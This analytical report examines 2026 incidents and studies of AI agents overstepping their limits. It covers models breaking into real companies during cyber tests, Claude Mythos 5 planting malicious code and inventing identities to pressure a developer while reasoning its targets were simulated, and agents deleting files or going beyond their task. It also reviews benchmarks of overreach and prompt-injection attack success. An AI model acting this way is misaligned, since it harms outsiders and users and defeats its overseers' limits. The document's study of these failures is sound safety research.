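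Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package into a public software library, where 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. Early in the run, the model had noted in its reasoning that on the real internet this would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the machine's calendar correctly showed 2026, which it took as proof of a staged environment.

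The third model, an internal research version, also broke into a real company's application. Later in the run it found that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped without being told to.

Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with more advanced models responding better, but rightly cautions that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. Each incident used a different scenario, so the models did not see the same signs that a target was real. The one model that stopped did so in a single run, and Anthropic's six runs leave out any in which a model got online, recognised where it was and did not break into anything.

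Meta has disclosed much less. In early August it said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). The model then exploited a weakness in another company's service. Citing unnamed people, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had changed the company's internal systems. Meta's statement did not explain what the model had been told about its surroundings or whether it noticed that the target was real. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) called the statement "very brief and vague". The incident is good evidence that the network was open, but it provides almost no evidence about the model.

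In May, during another Irregular test, Gemini entered the systems of three companies. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after a report in the *Wall Street Journal*. The task concerned a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, and web searches for the name led the model to the other two, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said Gemini believed the sites were part of its test. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google also said the model stopped in each case and did not go against its training, and that there was therefore no need to announce the matter.

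It is less clear why Gemini stopped. TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* reports that it stopped after recognising that the organisations were real, while Complex's *Google's Gemini AI Reportedly Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests* reports that it stopped once it had confirmed that it had access. Only the first account shows restraint, since in the second the model may have finished what it set out to do. Google's transcripts could settle the question. ETV Bharat also contrasts Gemini with Claude, which it says did not stop when it realised that the companies were real. That is true of Opus 4.7 but not of Anthropic's internal model.

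### A network left open on purpose

Between 25 and 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran seven models on two simulated company networks, for a total of 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. To measure the models' full capabilities, it also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, nobody told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders, because AISI had not thought this instruction necessary for models with alignment training.

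AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic and stopped every run within about an hour. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

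Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts don't compare the models well, because most of the 17 came from one long chain of activity by a single agent and the models did not have the same number of runs. The table therefore counts affected runs. AISI reports that Sol's two actions came from one run, so the other nine affected runs were Mythos 5's. The figures for the remaining models also come from subtraction.

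| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Per run, Mythos 5 overstepped about seven times as often as Sol. If the two models had been equally likely to overstep, Mythos 5 would have accounted for nine or more of the ten affected runs only about 2 per cent of the time. That calculation assumes the runs were independent, but they were not, because one agent left accounts and messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them.

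The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) notes that AISI does not present the split between Mythos 5 and Sol as a comparison and has not established that the two models ran under matching conditions. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. If Mythos 5 received that prompt more often than Sol, the prompt would explain part of the gap, though AISI says agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed.

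The kind of action matters too. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Sol's run and four Mythos 5 runs connected attack tools on the test machine to outside services. For that behaviour alone, the rates are 9 per cent and 3 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only Mythos 5 tried to deceive real people.

### Whether Mythos 5 took the targets for real

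Anthropic defends its models largely by pointing to what they took to be true. It calls its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", since the models had been told there was no internet and arguably had reason to treat what they found as simulated. But a false statement about the network cannot explain why Mythos 5 reasoned similarly in AISI's test, where it had openly been given internet access. In the reasoning that iTnews quotes, the agent judged it more likely than not that GitHub was the real site, yet it went on to treat the two developers it had found there as part of the test.

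In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI later tested how much the model's view of its targets affected its behaviour. They went back to just before the agent submitted its malicious code. To the summary that context compaction had produced, they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they let Mythos 5 continue, with a simulator in place of the internet.

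After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when the researchers asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section explicitly ordering it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

It often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues classed 15 types of argument as clearly invalid, and every one supported the conclusion that let the attack proceed. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training for task completion produces it.

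If the researchers are right, Anthropic's explanation partly reverses cause and effect. The model may have concluded that the targets were simulated because it was already pursuing the attack. The evidence is indirect, since much of it, like the explanation Crane published, is the model's account of its reasons, and the researchers had no information about how Anthropic trained the model. Their view does fit Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5's conduct in the software package case fell short whatever the model believed about its environment, and that the company will train against such conduct.

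### How much a shared fault can show

The testers were responsible for the open network in both sets of incidents, because no model opened it. A model's actions once online are partly evidence about the model. In the formula for lasting harm, an open network without classifiers pushes the pass rate towards 1 for every model, much as a bypass mode does. If the models also face the same task and instructions, any remaining difference in how often they attack outsiders comes from how often they propose such attacks.

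Taken at face value, AISI's figures indicate that both the model and the set-up contributed heavily to the attacks. Replacing Mythos 5 with Sol would have cut the share of affected runs from 21 to 3 per cent. Limiting the network to the few sites the agents needed for their tools would probably have cut it to almost nothing with either model. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and disabled classifiers. These conditions made the attacks possible but were not enough to cause them, since five other models took no unsanctioned action in 44 runs.

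Later planned comparisons agree with the live runs about Mythos 5 and Sol. In simulated tests, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and Sol in 7 per cent. The comparisons are less clear about whether newer models are safer. More recent Claude models attacked far less often, but they more often recognised the runs as alignment tests. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) found more unsanctioned behaviour in Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, though Astra usually stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

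Irregular's cases would make a good comparison if the models had met the same test, but accounts differ on whether they did. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* claims that the public disclosures all stem from one scenario, in which staff had chosen a company name that turned out to match a real domain, and that several customers' models ran into it. Anthropic says its three incidents each involved a different scenario. Woodward, a critic quoted by The Record, objects that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". The closest match is probably between Opus 4.7's four runs and the Gemini run that reached the real company of the same name. Meta's model may have met that scenario too. This comparison between laboratories has the most similar set-ups but the least published detail about the models' behaviour.

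The instructions may have differed as well. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but Meta and Google have not disclosed what they told theirs. Irregular writes that its scenario gave the model the target's internal addresses. Anthropic says its prompt set no limits on where to look. Both statements can be true, but they leave different impressions. Attacking a site elsewhere is harder to excuse if the model was given the target's address than if it was told only to find a company by name.

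Irregular argues that the incident shows nothing notable about any particular model, because the real site was so poorly protected that most advanced models could have broken into it. That explains how Opus 4.7 was able to get in, but not why it continued after recognising that the company was real.

The testers' overall rates also depend heavily on the set-up and on what each tester counted, so they mostly describe the tests rather than the models. Irregular puts such incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, Anthropic's six runs amount to about 1 in 23,500, and AISI's rate was 1 in 12. AISI counted any unsanctioned action, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. AISI's agents also had open internet access from the start.

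Irregular, Anthropic and AISI have each acknowledged a part in what happened. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Meta's statement pointed to Irregular, and the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta that "misconfigurations" with testing partners are unacceptable when so much is at stake. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. Replays of the AISI run partly support this, since an explicit order stopped Mythos 5 in 22 of 25 samples. To stop it in the other three, the testers would have needed a network that did not reach the target.

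## What collections of user reports show

A collection of reports can show which kinds of failure recur and which occur together, though each report is as partial as the case reports above. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 reports and describe their work as the first systematic study of agents misusing files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, before Cursor and Anthropic made automatic approvers the default.

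### How the researchers sorted 290 reports

Of the 290 reports, 205 are GitHub issues, public posts where users report faults to a program's developers. Another 31 come from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of software security flaws. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports, Codex for 61, Cursor for 37, Gemini for 32 and Copilot for 28, and eight other harnesses share the remaining 35. The collection excludes cases in which the user explicitly asked for the destructive action.

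The researchers sorted the reports into 158 incidents of confirmed harm, 49 exploits (demonstrated ways to attack the agent) and 83 weaknesses (flaws with no demonstrated effect). Overwriting files was the most common harm among the incidents and exploits (44 per cent), followed by deletion (39 per cent) and leaked secrets (17 per cent). Where the researchers could tell whether the user recovered, 40 per cent of the harms were at least partly permanent. Outcomes were better in the published cases, where Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane all got their data back.

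To identify causes, the researchers read 100 reports and wrote definitions for a set of labels. An AI agent then labelled all 290 reports, which also served as a check on the first 100. The researchers reviewed its output and revised the definitions. They do not report how often two people working separately would choose the same label.

| Cause | Reports (of 290) | What the label covers |
|---|---|---|
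| **Model, any cause** | **168** | |
| Wrong goal | 76 | Does something other than what the user asked |
| Wrong scope | 50 | Understands the task but extends it too far |
| Incorrect tool use | 27 | Writes a command that does not do what it intended |
| Ignored instruction | 38 | Has the user's rule in its context and breaks it |
| Evicted instruction | 28 | Breaks a rule that has dropped out of its context |
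| Prompt injection | 21 | Follows instructions that an attacker planted in a file or web page |
| **Harness, any cause** | **218** | |
| Rigid policy | 130 | Fixed permissions that are too loose or too strict for the task |
| Shell loophole | 77 | Rules on built-in tools that do not cover shell commands |
| Effect-blind filter | 52 | Checks the text of a command and not its effect |
| Sandbox misfit | 41 | Blocks legitimate work, or leaves files exposed inside it |
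| **User, any cause** | **105** | |
| Automatic approval | 80 | Runs the agent in a bypass mode or similar |
| Uninformative prompt | 31 | Approves a command whose effect the prompt does not show |

The subtypes overlap, so their counts add up to more than the totals above them. In one case of a wrong goal, an agent deleted files its user had asked it to archive. In one case of wrong scope, an agent was asked to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code. In one case of incorrect tool use, an agent tried to delete a file whose name was a single tilde. The shell reads an unquoted tilde as the user's home folder, so the command deleted that folder instead.

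Harness failures often come from a mismatch between what a rule covers and what a command does. A filter that approves a familiar command may also approve it with arguments that make it do something else. A sandbox can block a test suite or access to a graphics processor, and some users turn it off after repeated offers to rerun commands outside it. Users who keep it on can still lose any file it lets the agent write to.

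### Why the shares add up to 169 per cent

The model is a cause in 168 of the 290 reports (58 per cent), the harness in 218 (75 per cent) and the user in 36 per cent. The model and harness counts add up to 96 more than the number of reports, so both must be causes in at least 96 reports and could both be causes in as many as 168.

One Cursor user's loss involved all three. The user turned off the harness's deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. The files might have survived if the user had left the protection on or if the model had deleted only duplicates. A count that recorded only one cause per incident would leave out the others.

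Some harms occurred without a harmful proposal from a model. Three reports describe version 3.20.0 of Cline, another coding agent, deleting recently edited files when a task ended or the user cancelled it. One of them traces the fault to a missing check in the harness's code for reverting changes. Cursor users similarly reported that the program deleted the whole file when they clicked to reject an edit. The product of three probabilities given earlier leaves out such harms because it starts from a harmful proposal.

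### How the totals depend on the labels

The split between model and harness partly depends on how the researchers classified the reports. They list evicted instructions under the model, but the harness does the compaction, so there is a good case for moving those 28 reports to the harness. Ten of them would still count toward the model's total because they are also labelled as ignored instructions. Moving the evicted-instructions label would leave the model with between 150 and 168 reports and the harness with between 218 and 246. Often, as with Yue's inbox, nobody can tell which label is right, because a user who sees an agent break a rule rarely has the exact text that the model received.

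In an earlier version of the paper, Zhong and colleagues counted the harness as a cause in 226 of the same 290 reports, and the *Study breakdown* page on the YoloFS website also gives that figure. The earlier version had an additional label, applied to 22 reports, for harnesses that keep no record of an agent's changes and so cannot undo them. The published version drops that label and leaves the counts for the other harness subtypes unchanged, so the eight reports no longer in the total apparently had no other harness cause.

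Whether a missing undo feature counts as a cause depends on what one thinks a harness should provide. If every harness should be able to undo an agent's changes, the label applies to far more than 22 reports, since about 72 describe harm that was at least partly permanent, although undo would not help with leaked passwords. The researchers also built YoloFS to provide such features, which gives them some reason to look for failures there.

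The model proposed and the harness allowed almost every harmful command that ran, so a broad definition of cause would put nearly every incident in both columns. The researchers evidently used a narrower test, applying the harness label where a guardrail failed or a policy suited the task badly. But a policy that allowed something harmful will usually look too loose in hindsight. The earlier version also calls the model "the root cause" in 58 per cent of reports and describes the harness as merely "involved" in 226, although the labels don't rank one cause above the other.

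### Whether the harness leads among real accidents

The harness accounts for 50 more reports than the model, but this does not show that harnesses cause more accidents. GitHub issues make up 205 of the reports, or 71 per cent of the collection, and issue trackers exist for reporting faults in programs. Most of the 132 exploits and weaknesses also concern program flaws almost by definition, since a permission setting that does nothing is a weakness even if no model ever takes advantage of it.

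A fair comparison uses only the 158 incidents, but Zhong and colleagues do not publish causes for each group separately. Their totals also include 132 exploits and weaknesses. Even if all 132 had a harness cause, 86 incidents would still have one. By the same reasoning, the model contributed to at least 36 incidents. Either number could be as high as 158, so the totals do not show which cause was more common among incidents.

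The harness leads by 50 overall, but the model leads among the incidents if the harness is ahead by more than 50 among the other 132 reports. The table shows three possible splits.

| Assumed causes among the 132 exploits and weaknesses | Incidents with a harness cause | Incidents with a model cause |
|---|---|---|
| Same proportions as in the whole collection (harness 99, model 76) | 119 | 92 |
| Harness ahead by exactly 50 (harness 110, model 60) | 108 | 108 |
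| Harness in all 132, model in the 49 exploits only | 86 | 119 |

Zhong and colleagues describe each report in a line or two, and these descriptions suggest that the actual split is near the second row or below it. About 30 of the 61 Codex entries describe only excessive approval requests or a sandbox that broke legitimate work. About 20 of the 97 Claude Code entries likewise describe only trouble with prompts, permission settings or the sandbox. If the researchers classified these as weaknesses with no model cause, these entries alone would produce a gap of about 50. Software vulnerabilities in other harnesses would widen the gap, and weaknesses that they blamed on the model alone would narrow it.

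The model probably contributed to at least as many of the actual accidents as the harness did. This estimate is based on brief descriptions, and the researchers could check it in minutes by publishing their labels for each report.

The descriptions also suggest that some reports are not independent. Five of the 28 Copilot reports have issue numbers between 14016 and 14021, and all five describe Copilot emptying or deleting code. They may come from one faulty release or one user, although the researchers removed reports they recognised as duplicates.

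### What Reddit users complain about

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and looked for failures in which an agent handled a task in a way its user had not expected. They excluded outages and cases where the agent simply couldn't do the task, such as solving a coding problem. A language model identified 6,623 separate qualifying failures, in 23 categories, across 4,367 posts.

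The two categories closest to overreach were unsanctioned scope expansion, meaning work outside the task, at 7.5 per cent of the instances (498), and taking a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking, at 4.2 per cent (276). Three smaller categories (bypassing a security control, stepping outside an assigned role, and giving too much power to subordinate agents) bring the total to 14.4 per cent. Breaking an explicit instruction alone made up 13.0 per cent. The most common complaint, at 15.4 per cent, was that the agent kept running without making progress.

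These categories describe what the user experienced and do not separate the model's behaviour from the harness's. A complaint that an agent deleted a folder without asking falls into the 4.2 per cent whether the harness failed to show a prompt it should have shown or the user had chosen a bypass mode, in which only the model could have stopped to ask.

The 498 instances of scope expansion make up 7.5 per cent of all instances, at most 11 per cent of the posts that describe a failure, and at most 0.3 per cent of all the posts collected. Even the last figure is a poor measure of how often agents exceed their task, since people also go to these communities for news and advice.

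Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 regular users of agents to test whether the Reddit figures match users' experience. Each participant read short scenarios describing five of the categories of failure and said whether they had experienced each one. The ranking of categories on Reddit had essentially no correlation with the ranking by experience (0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement). Excessive flattery or apology made up only 1.3 per cent of the Reddit instances, but 13 of the 16 people asked about it had experienced it. Exposure of private information made up almost twice as large a share of the Reddit instances, but only one of the 14 people asked had experienced it.

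The survey is small, with 14 to 17 people judging each category, and it measures whether someone has ever encountered a failure, not how often. It is still good evidence that the failures people post about differ from the ones they usually encounter. Participants also rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice, so user reports may miss some of the most serious harms.

Of the labels that the language model applied to the posts, 95 per cent were right, but it missed about a third of those that human annotators had applied. It probably missed a larger share in the full collection, because 70 of the 95 posts used for the check were ones it had already flagged.

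Breaches of instructions or plans fell from 31 to 21 per cent of the reported failures over the period, while complaints about wasted time and resources rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models may have become better at following instructions and that users responded by delegating larger tasks. But these are shares of a total, so an increase in one kind of complaint lowers the shares of the others even if their numbers stay the same.

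### What incident databases add

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 published incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar catalogue, AIAAIC, into 12 failure modes that can overlap. It also records how much autonomy the agent had when it failed. Of the incidents, 453 were low-autonomy, meaning a person was involved in each contribution the agent made, and 242 were high-autonomy, meaning the agent led the work.

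The most common mode in Wang and colleagues' data is boundary violation, where an agent goes beyond what the user thought they had delegated. It appears in 261 incidents, 170 at low autonomy and 91 at high, which is 38 per cent of each group. The equal shares do not show that autonomy has no effect on overreach, because the mode covers much more than agents taking unauthorised actions. It includes an image generator that lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the sizes of these counts, which cover only what the databases record.

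They do argue that the way people deploy an agent strongly affects what they can see, stop or undo when it fails, so one model doing one task can fail differently in two set-ups. With the same model and the same command, the film editor might get a prompt, a refusal or a deletion, depending on the set-up. The claim is less secure as a finding from the 695 incidents, because the incidents at the two levels of autonomy involved different products and tasks.

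These collections also repeat the errors and disputed claims in their sources. Wang and colleagues write that Amazon's Kiro bypassed a required two-person sign-off. The employees who spoke to the *Financial Times* said nobody had to get that approval. "Bypassed" makes a gap in the company's controls sound like something the agent did.

The coverage is also incomplete. When Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the database entries that their search had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, about 230 more would be missing. All 23 fitted the existing modes, which is good evidence that the list is reasonably complete, at least for the kinds of failure that get into these databases.

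### Why reports cannot give a rate

A collection of user reports can include nearly every kind of failure without showing how often each kind occurs. One good report is enough to establish that a kind of failure exists, so collections are useful to anyone checking a harness for gaps. Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of actions agents took and the proportion of failures people reported.

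Claude Code's 97 reports against Cursor's 37 are not evidence that Claude Code is riskier, because Claude Code may have more users, or users who are more inclined to file public issues. Suppose one harness has 100 reports of deleted files and another has 50, but users of the first ran ten times as many tool calls. If both groups reported the same share of failures, the second harness would be five times as likely to delete files on each call. The vendors' usage logs contain at least some of the missing figures, but none of the three collections uses them.

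When researchers give a report both a model label and a harness label, they judge that both contributed. The labels don't show how much each contributed because, as with a single case report, nobody reran the events with a different model or harness.

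## Experiments that change the model or the harness

In 2026 several groups reran tasks with a different model or harness. Most of them ran the same kinds of task with every pairing of model and harness and counted the bad outcomes. The agents worked on isolated machines or with simulated services, so the bad outcomes caused no real losses.

The groups disagree widely about whether the model or the harness matters more, partly because they included different models and harnesses and partly because they counted different things.

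### Different models in the same harness

*SWE-Misbehavior* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents about 7,400 routine programming jobs in copies of 115 real projects. Typical jobs are completing a function, moving it to another file or deleting a named file. After each run, the researchers compared the project's files with the originals. The table shows how often agents in two open-source harnesses deleted a file that the job gave them no reason to delete. It covers only jobs that involve adding, moving or deleting files, where a mistaken deletion is more likely than in most work.

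| Harness | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents | 24.0% | 8.0% | 17.5% |
| OpenHands | 16.5% | 17.0% | 8.5% |

Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini removes two thirds of the unrequested deletions in smolagents but makes almost no difference in OpenHands. These models date from 2025, and current ones may delete less, but in later experiments with newer models, the effect of changing the model also depended on the harness.

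*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) is a broader test of overreach, by researchers mainly at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon universities. They expanded 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded what its user had asked for into 286 tasks. Each task specifies the instruction, what counts as finishing, and which actions fall outside the authorisation. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but may not post there from the user's account, even if the post does no damage.

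The researchers ran every task with four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, in three harnesses, which made 6,864 runs in total. Agents overreached in 19.2 per cent of the runs, according to a language model that agreed with a human annotator on 97 of 100 sampled runs.

The averages for the four models ranged from 15.4 to 23.7 per cent, a difference of 8.3 points. The averages for the three harnesses ranged from 18.1 to 19.7 per cent, a difference of 1.6 points. The harness mattered more for individual models than these averages suggest. GPT-5.6 Sol overreached in 13.5 per cent of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9 per cent in Anthropic's.

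The 19.2 per cent is not an estimate of how often agents overreach in ordinary use. The researchers based every task on a case where an agent had already overreached, then added pressures that might tempt another agent to do the same. They also counted only the forbidden actions listed for each task, so an agent could pass despite taking other unauthorised actions.

The models overreached about as often at high reasoning effort (19.1 per cent) as at low effort (19.3 per cent). Agents that consulted the user before finishing overreached in 14.0 per cent of runs, against 21.6 per cent for the rest. The gap persisted after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, effort and subject area. But the agents chose when to ask, so asking may be a sign of a cautious run and not the reason it went well. The simulated user answered every question and never agreed to anything out of scope, whereas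 a real user might have agreed, as Grigorev did.

### What the user's wording changes

Overreach can also change when the model and the harness both stay the same. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) ran matched scenarios with and without a statement in the prompt of what the agent was allowed to touch. In Claude Code, the rate of unauthorised actions was zero with the statement and 17.1 per cent without it. Removing the statement raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points on every model they compared across harnesses.

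In any of these experiments, a prompt that states the limits will make the model look more careful than it is with a user who, like the film editor, states none. Explicit limits seem to work well in short tests, but an agent broke the code freeze that Lemkin declared during a project that had run for days.

### The same model in different harnesses

In *The Harness Is the Model* (November 2026), Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, tested whether the harness affects how well a model follows banking rules. Four open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) served customers of a simulated bank, who asked for things like refunds, transfers and withdrawal from a loan. A run counted as correct if the agent took no forbidden action and did not refuse anything the rules required.

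Each model ran the same 156 cases in five harnesses:

- a pipeline that looked up all the facts in advance and asked the model for a single decision
- a loop in which the model called tools itself, with the bank's manual in its context
- the same loop, but with the manual available only through a search tool
- the same loop with a long, harmless customer history added
- the same loop with a second copy of the model reviewing each action and message before it went out

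Averaged over the four models, the harnesses differ little, from 87.3 to 92.1 per cent correct. But the gap between the best and worst harness was 11.5 points, or 18 of the 156 cases, for qwen3.8-flash-next, compared with 1.9 points for another model. Qwen3.8-flash-next ranked first of the four models with the reviewer and last when it had to search for the manual. Huyut cautions that a formal test of whether the harness effect differs between models was suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.07).

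Customers may withdraw from a loan within 14 days of signing. The agents often miscounted the days, and no harness in the experiment fixed this. They handled 66.7 per cent of loan withdrawals correctly with or without the reviewer. The reviewer was the same model as the agents, so it probably made the same mistake. Across all the rules, however, the reviewer cut violations from 9.6 to 6.4 per cent and did not make the agents refuse more permitted requests.

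*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in five coding harnesses, 51 pairings in all, on 212 tasks that each contain a danger, either in the user's own request or in a file or a command's output. An agent that cannot do the work will look safe, so the researchers also made a harmless version of each task. They scored a pairing only on tasks whose harmless version it had completed in all four attempts. A task counted as harmful if the agent did harm in any of four runs, which makes the rates higher than they would be for single runs.

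GLM-5.3 showed the largest change, doing harm on 28.4 per cent of tasks in Mini-SWE-agent, a very simple harness, and on 77.0 per cent in Codex. It completed 96.2 per cent of the twins in both harnesses, so competence does not explain the difference.

One possible explanation is the instruction in Codex's standing text to "keep going until the query is completely resolved", which Mini-SWE-agent lacks. In one Codex run, a user asked Kimi K3 to publish a software release and make customers' support files downloadable without a login. The model reasoned that this would expose sensitive data and that it should perhaps pause. It then cited the harness's instructions to work autonomously and without approvals, and published the release. In another run with the same instructions, Kimi K3 took them to be about finishing tasks, not overriding its judgment, and stopped.

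The designer and the model both contributed to what happened in the first of those runs. Transcripts like these make the explanation plausible, but they cannot show how much harm the instruction causes overall. Kimi K3's rate was only 4 points higher in Codex than in Mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3's was nearly 49 points higher. Deleting the instruction from Codex and repeating the runs would test the explanation directly.

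Feng and colleagues conclude that the choice of harness matters more for stronger models. They compared results task by task in the three harnesses that every model used, and found that stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to do harm on a task in one harness but avoid it in another. The two weakest models did harm on 81 to 98 per cent of tasks in each of these harnesses, so there were few tasks on which the choice of harness could have made a difference.

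The overall rates do not show the same pattern. Between the best and worst of the three shared harnesses, the rates differ by about 10 points on average for the two weakest models and about 8 for the nine stronger ones. The difference is 17 points for GLM-5.3 but only 3 for Kimi K3. It is safer to conclude that some strong models are very sensitive to their harness, and that strength alone does not predict which ones.

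The same change of harness can also affect models in opposite directions. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) measures how often agents damage correct work after a user wrongly tells them it contains an error. Grok 4.5's rate was 27.3 per cent in Claude Code and 43.1 per cent in OpenCode. MiniMax M3's rate was highest in Claude Code and 7 to 12 percentage points lower in the other three harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate stayed between 47.9 and 49.9 per cent in all four.

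A model does not always perform best in its maker's own harness. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, ran five models, each in its maker's harness and in a plain shared one. They checked whether the agent established the necessary facts before acting, for example by confirming that a charge was a duplicate before refunding it. Four models did better in the maker's harness, by 2.1 to 5.5 points, but GLM-5.2 did 3.3 points worse. In the shared harness, the best and worst models were about 23 points apart.

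### Attacks hidden in the agent's material

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 pairings drawn from six models and three open-source harnesses (OpenClaw, Nanobot and Hermes). Each of its 128 cases combined an innocent request from the user with a hostile instruction hidden in something the agent read while doing the work, such as a web page, a plugin description or a configuration guide. The attack succeeded in 12.6 to 80.9 per cent of runs, depending on the pairing.

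These rates measure how easily an outsider can steer an agent, so they are poor evidence about unprompted mistakes. Nobody was attacking PocketOS, Grigorev or the film editor, and few of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected involve planted instructions. The rates of the two kinds of failure also do not rise and fall together. In matched pairs of tasks, Zhang and colleagues found more overreach under ordinary pressures (23.5 per cent) than under malicious ones (17.6 per cent).

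Four models ran in all three harnesses, so their results form a complete grid:

| Attack success | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

GLM-5.2 is more than four times as easy to attack in OpenClaw as in Nanobot. In one case, it released replacement credentials in OpenClaw but refused the equivalent request in Nanobot. Bai and colleagues suggest that the harnesses differ in how they show the model where text came from and what the user has authorised, but say single runs cannot prove this. Moving from OpenClaw to Hermes makes GLM-5.2 harder to attack but DeepSeek-V4-Pro easier.

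Agents often noticed a danger but did not avoid it. MiniMax M3 in OpenClaw identified a security risk in 97.9 per cent of runs, yet the attack succeeded in 31.2 per cent. Kimi K3 in Codex had the same problem, as did the Claude model that carried on after recognising a real company during a security test.

### Splitting a gap between the model and the harness

This grid can be used to work out how much the model and the harness each contribute to a difference in results. Kimi K2.6 in OpenClaw is the worst pairing, at 80.87 per cent, and GLM-5.2 in Nanobot is the best, at 12.60 per cent, a gap of 68.27 points. GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw, at 54.70 per cent, and Kimi K2.6 in Nanobot, at 55.20 per cent, fall between them.

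If someone starts with the worst pairing of model and harness and changes the model first, attack success falls from 80.87 to 54.70, a drop of 26.17 points. Changing the harness next lowers it to 12.60, a further drop of 42.10 points. When the changes are made in this order, the harness seems to matter more.

If the harness changes first instead, the rate falls from 80.87 to 55.20, a drop of 25.67 points, and the new model then lowers it to 12.60, a drop of 42.60. The model seems to matter more in this order, but whichever component changes last accounts for the larger share of the total drop.

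A common solution is to average over both orders, a method that game theorists call the Shapley value:

- Model: (26.17 + 42.60) / 2 = 34.4 points
- Harness: (42.10 + 25.67) / 2 = 33.9 points

The split is almost exactly even, partly because of a convention. If the two improvements simply added up, GLM-5.2 in Nanobot would score 80.87 − 26.17 − 25.67, or about 29.0 per cent, but it scores 12.6. The 16.4-point difference comes only from combining the two improvements. Averaging treats the two sides alike, so it assigns 8.2 of those points to each, but no measurement supports an equal division over any other.

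The pairings also determine the result. The next table keeps the move from OpenClaw to Nanobot but changes which models are involved.

| Change of model | Total fall (points) | Credited to the model | Credited to the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 to GLM-5.2 | 68.3 | 34.4 | 33.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 to MiniMax M3 | 54.1 | 39.0 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro to GLM-5.2 | 41.4 | 12.0 | 29.4 |

The model's share of the improvement is half in the first row, nearly three quarters in the second and under a third in the last, although all three rows involve the same two harnesses and the same 128 cases. None of these figures measures how responsibility is divided, but someone could cite the second row to argue that the model is mostly to blame, or the last to criticize the harness.

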